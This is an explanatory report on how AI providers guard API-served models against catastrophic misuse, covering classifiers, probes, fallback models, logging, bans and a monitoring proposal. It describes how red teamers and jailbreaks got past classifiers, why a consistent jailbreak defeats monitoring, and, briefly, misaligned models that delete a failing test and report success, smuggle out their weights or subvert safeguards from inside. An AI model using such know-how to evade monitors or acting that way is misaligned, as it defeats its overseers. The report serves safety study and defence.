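# Misuse Safeguards for AI Models Served Through an API, Compared with Other Controls on Catastrophic Risk

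## Models served through an API, and the risks at issue

An application programming interface, or API, lets people and programs send requests to an AI model that stays on its provider's computers. The term here also covers chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models this way. Because every request and answer passes through computers the provider controls, the provider can refuse requests, block answers, keep records and close accounts. Misuse safeguards use such measures to stop users from getting a model's help with serious harm. The safeguards against catastrophic risks mostly concern biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems.

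The provider does not release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs very little, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their models' weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a range of access, from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

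### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacology student wants help from Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, with an essay on medicines that come from snake venom. A provider can first intervene when the student opens an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical provider that verifies the user's identity at this point, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. This makes it harder for anyone the provider later bans to come back under another name.

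When the student sends the question, it is checked by classifiers, separate automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to Fable 5.2 and cover everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory. A passage in an attachment can therefore trigger a block even when the typed question is harmless.

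If the request gets through, the model may still decline it, because developers train their models to turn down certain requests (refusal training). If the model begins to answer, a classifier can still cut the answer off partway. For flagged questions in biology and offensive cybersecurity, Anthropic has an older or less capable Opus model answer instead, with a label showing which model replied. This fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but programmers who use the API directly have to set it up. Until they do, they get back only a notice that the model stopped. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

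The provider can also act after the model has answered. Some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept the prompts and outputs of its strongest models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends this rule to most business customers whose data the company previously did not store. By default no employee can read the records, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged. Some businesses have privacy duties that are hard to reconcile with this rule. Anthropic planned to let them hold the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control, in phases from fall 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been testing another arrangement, in which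 it would receive a narrow safety signal and never see the underlying prompts or answers.

The provider decides how to respond to a bad pattern. The hypothetical company that Clymer and colleagues describe first suspends the account, then warns the user, and then bans the account. It reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards and updates its models every 24 hours to fix these weaknesses.

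Suppose the student downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented machine. There is no account with the developer, no classifier unless the student installs one, and no log that the developer can search. Refusal training comes with the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that a motivated holder can remove it. The developer also cannot take the release back, because private copies remain even if hosting sites delete theirs, though deletion does put off casual users. A provider that finds a hole in its API safeguards can close it for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people adopt it. Open release still has benefits: researchers can examine the model, small organisations can adapt it to their needs, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

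### Six terms

Misuse means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. A pupil who has a model forge a sick note is misusing it, though the harm is minor. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims or acting in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant might delete a test that exposed a fault instead of fixing the fault, then report success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the bad intent is the user's or the AI system's.

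Knowledge or ability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins will stop some people who want to poison someone, but it will also block many pharmacologists. Each harmless request it blocks is a false positive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, around the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

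A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, if a museum's chatbot is meant to discuss only the collection, a visitor who persuades it to write a football report has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so the user doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A chess beginner who owns a good manual gains little from a model that repeats it, but a good deal from one that finds the mistakes in the beginner's own games. The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. OpenAI's framework measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates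 AI models. Clymer and colleagues instead compare the world with a given assistant to the same world without it. The two methods can give very different results. If a free open-weight model already provides certain help, a new hosted model that provides the same help may show large uplift over the tools of 2021 and hardly any over those available today.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. Such harm could happen in at least four ways, which differ in whether the provider ever checks the dangerous request.

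Someone with an account may ask a hosted model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. API safeguards are meant to address this kind of misuse. Every exchange passes through the provider's servers, so each of the checks described above has a chance to work.

The same person may instead use open or stolen weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats released weights as a shared international problem, since the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release. Theft would have much the same result, except that thieves would target the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. API safeguards have no effect on a copy that someone else runs. They can only make copying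 a little harder. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers against distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another model's answers.

A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe that no user asked for. API safeguards offer partial protection against this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, notes that automated detection applies to misalignment as well as misuse. A classifier that blocks attack code can block it whether the user or the model initiated the attack. But a company also uses its models internally, often before any customer does, and this use need not go through the checks applied to customers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety practices, raises particular concern about a future model that subverts its safeguards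 from inside the company.

The people who control a model could misuse it themselves. They might be a company's leaders, a government with power over the company, or insiders who secretly train the model to serve them. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user brings about "against the intent of the developer", which excludes this case. API safeguards don't protect against it either, since these people can switch them off or work around them.

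These categories overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Companies still plan for the categories separately, and unevenly. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven contain separate commitments to secure model weights. In METR's list of the threats each policy covers, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI have an entry that names misalignment or loss of control, and no company has one for misuse by its own leadership.

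### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or accept that the model has or may have it and argue that safeguards contain it. Engineers call either argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inability argument works. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs stand-in tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out the real plans. The developer trains the model specifically to do these tasks, and if it still fails, concludes that the model is not dangerous. The weak point is the list, because attackers may think of something the red team did not. The great advantage is that the test assumes no safeguards,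 so the conclusion should hold even for a stolen copy.

An argument from containment has more parts that can break. In the version that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work out, the danger comes from a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red team members try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how much time they need. From this, and from estimates of how long novices would keep trying, the developer calculates how much harm to expect with the safeguards in place. The quantity of interest is a difference:

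added risk = risk with the safeguarded model available − risk without the model

The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk stays below a set threshold. The red team keeps working after release, since more attackers will be trying once the model is public, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate exceeds the threshold. This calculation assumes that the novice has to go through the API. AI Lab Watch therefore counts two tasks in preventing misuse, guarding the API and securing the weights, because guarding the API does little to prevent misuse if the weights are not secure.

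*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that companies would first argue that their models were incapable of serious harm, and that this argument would fail as models improved. It added that there were no well-established methods yet for the arguments that would have to replace it. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each began to say that its most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology and that safeguards kept the risk down, as AI Lab Watch documents. For the most part, the companies had not shown that their models were dangerous but could no longer rule it out.

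A developer can need to rely on safeguards for some of a model's risks and on the model's lack of ability for others. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied on safeguards in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, where it treated the model as High capability. It relied on lack of ability in AI self-improvement, where the model fell short of High. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out cyber capabilities at Critical, the highest level in its framework. The following month it broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which it calls its first model to reach that level.

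The three main views differ on how much catastrophic risk passes through a provider's API and how much of that risk the provider's safeguards can stop. Supporters of API safeguards think that the most dangerous abilities appear first in hosted models, and that good checks can keep those abilities from attackers while it matters. Others, including AI Lab Watch, think that misuse through an API is a small part of the total risk, and that theft of weights and misalignment deserve more of the effort. A third group would place more emphasis on defences outside AI companies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the Frontier Model Forum classes as a societal safeguard and which can work regardless of which model the attacker used.

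## How refusals, classifiers and monitoring work together

Every check a provider runs lets some harmful requests through, so providers use several. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where a request that slips through a hole in one slice will usually hit the next. This works only if the checks miss different requests. If the same wording gets past both the model and the classifier that guards it, the second check adds little.

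### Identity checks and refusal training

The first check is on the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists defences against fraudulent accounts among the company's measures. These don't stop someone who has a clean record and signs up under a real name. Providers also learn little about their users from ordinary sign-up. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

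Refusal training takes place before release. Anthropic's safeguards staff test a model with requests that break the company's rules. When they find harmful answers, they work with the training teams to fix the problem, for example by changing the reward models, which score the model's answers during training. The model learns to decline requests for malicious code or help with a crime, and to tell these apart from ordinary discussion of a sensitive subject. Refusal training also covers subjects that have no classifier.

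Refusal training does much worse against people trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, all aimed at chemical weapons questions. Refusal training alone stopped only 14% of them.

A second comparison shows what each layer added. The researchers took a sample of prompts that human red teamers had written and ran them against the same model with more and more protection:

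| Protection | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low probably because the red teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. They had also designed their prompts for a model with refusal training, so the comparison understates how well that training works against someone who asks directly.

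### Training classifiers from written rules

Training a classifier takes many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, described a method that generates these examples from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers found that the permitted categories were essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifiers block.

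A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out requests where the first one started refusing instead. Software makes variants of the rest by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and an automated red team supplies new attacks. The researchers also mix in harmless conversations collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate a new training set.

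With this material they trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token it estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting the label of the complete answer from the text so far)

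The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier from moving too far from ordinary language modelling. The second trains it to recognise a harmful answer early. During training, the researchers gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score up to that token. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high score stops the answer permanently.

Blocking during the answer lets a chat product show words as they are generated, without first checking the whole answer. But a user may already have read part of a harmful answer before it is blocked, and faults in the surrounding software can delay the block. In one test, a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which for a while looked like a universal jailbreak.

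### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000 per jailbreak. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as the answer a model without safeguards would have given. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then try once more, whereas a real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback.

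Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies on self-reported hours and may be too high. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions at half the detail. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all of their reports. The questions varied a lot in difficulty, with the hardest answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

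Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's score of six out of ten to estimate the protection against a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer this kind of model only as an illustration. Independence is its weakest assumption, because a jailbreak that works at one step may well work at the next. An attacker can also make some use of partial answers.

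The prototype was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The researchers then added many more permitted categories, reset the thresholds and built new classifiers from a smaller model. With rules on chemical weapons, these classifiers raised the share of automated jailbreaks blocked from 14% to more than 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though by more for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

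So the paper's two main results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which nobody could have sold. The affordable version was tested with automated attacks and prompts from the first test, but no red teamers targeted it specifically.

### Judging request and answer together

The input classifier in this design checked only the request, and the output classifier checked only the answer. In further testing, red teamers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then, as the model writes its answer, repeatedly checks the answer together with the request.

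The jailbreaks that beat the older design also made the guarded model perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74% right normally, 49% under one of these jailbreaks and 32% under another. This protects somewhat against misuse, because an attacker who gets through receives poorer help. But the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

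The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger one. Because its flags lead only to a second check, the first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

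They then found a first stage that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

W stands for the weights, b is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

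A single odd token could trigger a simple probe, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also weight errors most heavily where the probe rates harm as most likely. This weighting penalizes confident false alarms heavily, but it doesn't penalize the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, which matters because many such exchanges begin innocently.

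On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did much better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so one more often catches what the other misses. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, but that matters less in a first stage, where a flag doesn't yet block anything.

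The final system runs the probe on all traffic and the Haiku classifier on whatever the probe flags, and weights their scores 55 to 45. The researchers tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block requests. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Human red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. The table compares it with the earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight weapons questions, got answers at least half as detailed as those of the unguarded model.

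| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

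The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but about one time in eight they would turn up one or none by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. This comparison is still imperfect because the questions and rewards changed during the testing.

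The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, defined here as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail it would give without safeguards. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

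### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the provider decides how high the score must be before the system blocks anything. Suppose that a provider gets a million requests, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and that its classifier performs as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Block if the score is above | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,900 |
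|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 9,500 more harmless ones, or 380 for each harmful request. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones, or 10,000 for each. The second step makes sense only if missing a harmful request is more than 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which may well be true for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people but isn't true for spam.

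By moving the threshold, the provider can only switch between rows of this table. To improve the results in those rows, it needs a better classifier, which it can try to build with new rules, more training data and probes. The provider can also make each false positive less disruptive for the user, for example by giving them a weaker model's answer instead of nothing.

The table also shows that a flag alone is weak evidence against a user. Even at the highest threshold, only about one in eight blocked requests is harmful, and at the lowest threshold only one in 500 is. If a provider closed an account after every block, most of the customers it removed would be innocent.

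### Claude Fable 5 in production

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with its classifier thresholds set to block a great deal. The company had limited Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of similar strength, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. To offer such a model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a further classifier for work on building frontier AI models, because the company fears that the model's help with this work could speed up developers with weaker safeguards.

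The cybersecurity safeguard follows the 2026 design. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier, and whether an exchange is blocked depends on both scores. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated red teams, emphasizing long tasks that the model does by itself, where much of the evidence appears only gradually. In ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The launch announcement reports that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress in its cyber tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

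The classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities, which either an attacker or a defender might make. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly then gets an attacker answers only to requests within this margin, and those answers are of little use for an attack. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to Anthropic, the jailbreaks known at the end of June had gotten answers only to requests within the margin, though outside testers were still looking for worse ones.

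A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. In early data this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The classifiers for Sonnet 4.5 would have refused only 0.05% of requests, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects. The safeguard also affected some users much more than others. At launch Fable passed almost every biology question to Opus, so a biologist would have met the safeguard constantly, though a novelist might never have noticed it.

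Fallback makes a false positive much less annoying, but it protects only to the extent that the fallback model is less capable. On ExploitBench, with safeguards off, the underlying model reached an average of 10.8 of 16 milestones on the way to a working attack, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.6. An attacker whom Fable refuses may therefore still get some help, subject to the safeguards on Opus. Stronger models later became the fallback, and by August Fable was sending biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own fallback for cybersecurity, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes. It uses the same combination of probe and classifier and sends flagged exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

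Users immediately noticed how strict the filters were. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but Anthropic as consistent in using them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) called them "overeager" and said they were tuned to avoid missing harm.

The safeguard against building frontier models caused more trouble, because at first it acted without notifying the user. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. The company conceded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and, within days of the launch, made the safeguard switch visibly to Opus like the others. Visible fallback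 gives attackers useful feedback, but customers can't rely on a model whose help may be limited without notice.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that fall back to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic gives no figure for dangerous requests, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

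### A second version for vetted users

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to people with a legitimate need for the abilities blocked in Fable 5. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has safeguards removed only in the areas each group needs. The first security partners received it without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

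Under this arrangement, an identity check again comes first, and it is much stricter than the one at ordinary sign-up. Vetting adds outside information about who is asking, which a classifier lacks when a vaccine researcher and an attacker use the same words. It doesn't protect against a vetted person who turns malicious or someone else who takes over the account, and it excludes researchers Anthropic hasn't approved yet.

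Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same division for version 5.1, with Fable open to all and Mythos limited to vetted partners. Version 5.2, from November, keeps this division. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two models differ only in their safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Access to Mythos has changed more since June. At first only existing partners could get it, but by November organisations could apply through two expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

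### Logs, bans and patches

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find misuse that no single conversation reveals, such as a propaganda operation whose requests each look like ordinary copywriting. Software summarises each interaction, then examines the summaries from one account together. Investigators also look for sudden jumps in an account's activity, compare their findings with outside reports and follow hacker forums.

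This kind of analysis uses the 30 days of records that Anthropic keeps for all traffic to Fable and Mythos, including requests that arrive through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also uses the records to find and correct false positives. It has ruled out using them to train new models, and it logs every time an employee looks at them.

The 30-day log retention period is a compromise. If someone spreads a project over six months, most of it will have been deleted from the logs before the pattern is complete, unless something raises an alarm earlier. Work divided among several accounts or providers is also hard to piece together. Analysis after the fact can't undo an answer the model has already given, so it is least effective against someone who needs only one good answer. It is most effective against long campaigns, where early discovery prevents the later stages.

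When businesses keep the records in their own cloud instead, Anthropic still analyses some of the data in connection with evidence of misuse, as TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported in September. This arrangement probably makes it harder to connect events across customers.

Anthropic can warn users and close accounts. It can also take the milder step of adding instructions to a conversation to steer the model away from producing spam or malware when a user seems to want it. Closing an account ends an ongoing campaign, but how long it keeps the person away depends on the identity checks at sign-up.

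A banned user can switch to another model. Police can still reach that person if the provider refers the case to them, but the provider can do this only if it knows who the user is. In June 2026, Anthropic committed to a broader kind of reporting. It promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them.

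A new jailbreak calls for a change to the safeguards themselves. The June 12 shutdown followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and by June 30 it reported that the classifier did so in more than 99% of cases. Fable was offline in the meantime, so no one could use the jailbreak.

The patch also made Fable flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A provider that responds to every report with a patch like this will gradually widen its safety margin, and will later have to spend time narrowing it again, as Anthropic did in biology.

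### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses a first stage that needs less compute than the second. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this first stage identifies the topic of an exchange, such as biology, and passes only exchanges on relevant topics to the stronger classifier. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for jailbreak attempts.

Filtering by topic is easier than detecting attacks because it doesn't require inferring the user's intent. But a topic filter sends all biology homework to the stage that uses more compute, and it fails if an attacker can disguise the subject. Anthropic's probe sends on less traffic, but it has to detect attacks from the model's activations.

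Google's commitment is more general, in that its policy includes measures against misuse of a deployed model. Customers and outside researchers can't learn from such a commitment how often the safeguards block harmless work or how many hours of attack the safeguards have withstood. Anthropic's two papers report both figures for the systems and questions the company chose to test.

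## The case that API safeguards can prevent catastrophic misuse

People who think API safeguards can prevent catastrophic misuse argue that even breakable safeguards are enough if they make an attack so slow, or so likely to lead to arrest, that attackers give up or the provider finds them before they succeed.

Safeguards teams at AI companies focus on people who would need a model's help over a long period. The protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 target extended help with weapons projects, not jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why. Making a biological weapon takes months, and someone without expertise would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works briefly, or that makes the answers much worse, is of little use to that person.

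Researchers who write safety cases have turned the same idea into estimates of risk. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, whose proposal is discussed below, thinks most people would do more good by working to prevent misaligned AI from taking over than by researching API misuse. But he also thinks companies can and should manage catastrophic misuse.

### Deterring casual and determined attackers

Even a weak safeguard may deter people who aren't very committed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses an economic model to compare two releases of the same open-weight model, one with default safeguards and one with almost none. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but some opportunistic users won't bother. The safeguarded release is better if the misuse it deters outweighs the trouble it causes defenders and any benefits people lose. This result is theoretical, and the economic model assumes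 the share of people deterred. Deterrence should be stronger on an API, where users can't remove the safeguards and the provider may know who they are.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested novices on computer-based biology tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Novices did much better with language models, often matching or beating experts, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. Outright refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, perhaps because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. However, people taking part in a study have no reason to fear a ban or a police investigation. The result is evidence against relying on refusals to discourage people, but we can learn little from it about whether the risk of being caught deters them.

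### Greenblatt's monitoring proposal

Greenblatt's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in January 2024 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out an argument based on exposure. At the time, people could jailbreak every leading model, and a decade of research on making models robust to attack had brought only slow progress. Greenblatt asked what a provider could do if robustness didn't improve.

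Greenblatt imagined a small team that wants to commit bioterrorism but has no top experts. The team would get stuck on its own, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did, but a model gives it the many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He assumed that getting this advice would take at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

Under the proposal, the provider first removes most biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model. Customers who need biology use a second model through a separate interface, which costs perhaps five times as much and requires identification such as a passport. The second model has refusal training, but the proposal doesn't depend much on it.

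Several automated monitors check the exchanges with this second model. They differ in their underlying models and training data, and some receive only the request, only the answer or only a paraphrase. A monitor is harder to evade if the attacker can't tell what it receives, but a monitor with partial input has less information.

Human experts then read the exchanges that the monitors rate as most suspicious. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider permanently bans the user and refers the case to the FBI. The provider also bans users who attempt jailbreaks, so attackers have few chances to practise on the real system and learn what gets past the monitors.

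Because a person confirms each case, it is acceptable for the monitors to flag many innocent users. But an attacker might finish before the review is complete, so Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts that have many queries waiting for review.

### The arithmetic of repeated queries

Suppose that the provider can afford to have people read 0.1% of all queries, and that at this level the monitors catch only 5% of a competent attacker's harmful queries. Most safeguards teams would regard a monitor that misses 95% of harmful queries as a failure. But if an attack needs 100 harmful queries, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a catch, then:

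chance of at least one catch = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Half of such attackers would be caught by their 14th query. The share caught depends heavily on how many queries an attack needs, as the following table shows. Its last two columns give the average number of attackers, out of 200, who would finish without being caught.

| Harmful queries needed | Chance of a catch, at 5% per query | Uncaught out of 200, at 5% per query | Uncaught out of 200, at 10% per query |
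|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 120 | 70 |
| 30 | 79% | 43 | 8 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 0.005 |

If attackers need 100 queries each, 200 independent attempts leave about 1.2 attackers uncaught on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Even one is too many if the weapon could start a pandemic. Greenblatt answers this objection with a rule that the company must shut down its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models. If the attackers came one after another, the provider would miss only about 0.02 of them on average before its fourth catch. The rule helps much less if many people attack at once.

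The table also shows that raising monitoring's catch rate from 5% to 10% reduces the number of uncaught attackers by a factor of more than 200 when an attack needs 100 queries, but by less than half when it needs ten.

The argument depends on attackers needing a lot of help. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might instead occasionally give an extremely good answer, so that between one and 30 queries would be enough to be dangerous. He doubts this would help much with bioterrorism, but thinks the disagreement may depend on that. Anthropic is also unsure whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. It expects someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continued help, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if that expectation were wrong.

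The number of queries needed may also fall as models improve, because a model that works by itself for hours can do a lot in response to one request. But a long task also gives monitors more material to examine, so counting requests probably understates the provider's chances of noticing misuse.

### When the same jailbreak works every time

The 99.4% figure holds only if getting one query past the monitors doesn't make it easier to get the next one past them. If an attacker has a jailbreak that gets past the monitors every time, the chance of catching the attack is zero, however many queries it takes.

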